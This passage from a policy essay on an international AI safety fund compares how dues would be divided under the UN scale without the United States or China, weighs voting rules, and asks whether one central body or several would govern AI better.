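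| Payer | All 193 UN members | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110.0 million | – | $137.5 million |
| China | $100.0 million | $128.2 million | – |
| Japan | $34.7 million | $44.4 million | $43.3 million |
| Germany | $28.5 million | $36.5 million | $35.6 million |
| United Kingdom | $20.0 million | $25.6 million | $24.9 million |
| France | $19.3 million | $24.7 million | $24.1 million |
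| India | $5.5 million | $7.1 million | $6.9 million |
| All others | $182.1 million | $233.5 million | $227.6 million |

Without the United States, the remaining members cover 78% of the original scale, so each would pay 28% more (1/0.78 ≈ 1.28). Japan's bill would rise by just under $10 million. Without China, each remaining member would pay 25% more.

If either the United States or China left, the other would probably object to its larger share of the budget. The UN caps each country's share at 22%, but China would owe 25.6% without the United States, and the United States would owe 27.5% without China. If the treaty kept the cap, Japan would pay $46.6 million in either case, 34% more than its initial contribution. If both countries stayed out, Japan would owe $59.7 million, 72% more than its initial contribution.

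Rich countries can afford these sums. The American share is less than 0.02% of the $600 billion that the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A fund could therefore replace either government's money more easily than that government's legal power to make AI companies let inspectors in.

Voluntary money is also harder to replace than dues. After the United States left WHO, China became the largest payer of compulsory dues, but The Star found that it did not become a large voluntary donor. An AI fund that lost a leading state's voluntary contributions would have no formula for dividing the shortfall among other states.

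### Equal votes and the two leading states

Suppose every UN member joins the fund and has one vote. The United States and China would together supply $210 million and cast two of the 193 votes. Under the UN scale, each of the poorest countries would pay at most 0.01% of the budget, or $50,000 here. Forty of those countries would pay no more than $2 million together but cast 40 votes. The other members could easily reach the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority even if the United States and China both voted against them.

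Most governments would have good reasons to want equal votes. They would live with the consequences of an AI accident even if their companies didn't cause it, and their support would make the fund's findings more credible. But the United States and China would be unlikely to let a large majority of other states decide which laboratories the fund's researchers may enter.

Allocating votes in proportion to money would give the leading states more protection. The United States and China would supply 42% of the money on the UN scale, so under the Global Environment Facility's 60% rule for contributions they could block a proposal together, but neither could do so alone. Such a rule might make both feel safer, but it would also let them stop the fund from examining something they both wanted to hide.

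The Montreal double majority would protect the United States and China even more if they formed their own voting group, because each could then veto any grant. Equal votes give them the least protection, and so far WAICO has attracted only China. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU member signed. Different voting rules probably wouldn't have changed that, given the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

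The founders could instead separate decisions about money from decisions about access. All members would vote on research grants, training and the budget, while each leading state would keep the right to approve inspections of its own companies. Leading states would then have less to fear from equal votes. But the most important inspections would depend on the consent of the inspected state, so the treaty would need to specify in advance when a state may refuse.

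The United States and China could also arrange verification between themselves instead of through the fund. On September 26, 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and each already has the expertise to check the other's methods. Other countries would then have to trust a deal they neither paid for nor voted on, although a fund could still pay their scientists to test any methods the two governments made public.

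### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international institutions to compare a single AI organisation with a collection of smaller ones. They found that a central body would have more political weight and could avoid duplicated work. Poor countries could also take part more easily, because a small foreign ministry cannot send experts to ten separate sets of meetings.

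*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* favours a system centred on the UN for similar reasons. It argues that countries' differing priorities and abilities have fragmented AI governance. Its contributors include Chinese and British researchers, though it comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, which is based in China.

A central body's political influence depends on who joins. WAICO has 38 founding members, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out even though they belong to BRICS alongside China. A group of ten national safety institutes that included the American and Chinese ones could have more influence over AI companies than a hundred-member treaty body without the United States or China.

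Cihon and his co-authors object mainly that a central body would be slow to set up and hard to change. Nine years passed between the first formal talks on a high seas treaty and the parties' first meeting, which supports the first point. The Global Environment Facility's amendment process supports the second. Defenders of a central body can reply that governments could start an interim fund before ratification, as the ozone treaty's parties did.

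The objection that treaties are too rigid is harder to answer, because AI changes faster than treaties do. Under Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal for a limit on training computation, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such limits, think regulators should revise them as often as every couple of months. A treaty could set only the voting rules and contributions and leave these technical decisions to a committee, but governments would then have to accept decisions from a committee they don't fully control.

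A government or industry could also capture a single organisation, gaining enough influence to make it serve their interests. Several funds would make this harder, because a researcher rejected by one for political reasons could apply to another. But that protection is weaker when the funds share donors, as the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project do. One well-run fund that limits each donor's share of its budget might be more independent than five small ones that rely on the same donors.

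Negotiators also face a trade-off between how many states join and how much the treaty requires of them. To attract 193 states, they may have to drop inspections or compulsory dues. A dozen states might agree to both, but the others could dismiss the result as a rich countries' club. The founders could start with strict duties for a few states and let others join the fund without accepting inspections. Members would then have to decide whether states exempt from inspections may vote on how inspectors work.

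The choice of institution matters less for research funding than for rules. If two organisations set conflicting safety standards, developers could choose the weaker one. In research, separate funds can support competing verification methods, and both may be useful, especially if researchers backed by one fund find a flaw in the other's method. The main drawbacks of several research funds are extra staff and repeated applications, which governments could reduce with a common application form like the Alignment Project's.

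Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could do good, but locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. WAICO and Pax Silica are a poor sign so far, since under its draft warning Washington would punish countries for belonging to both.
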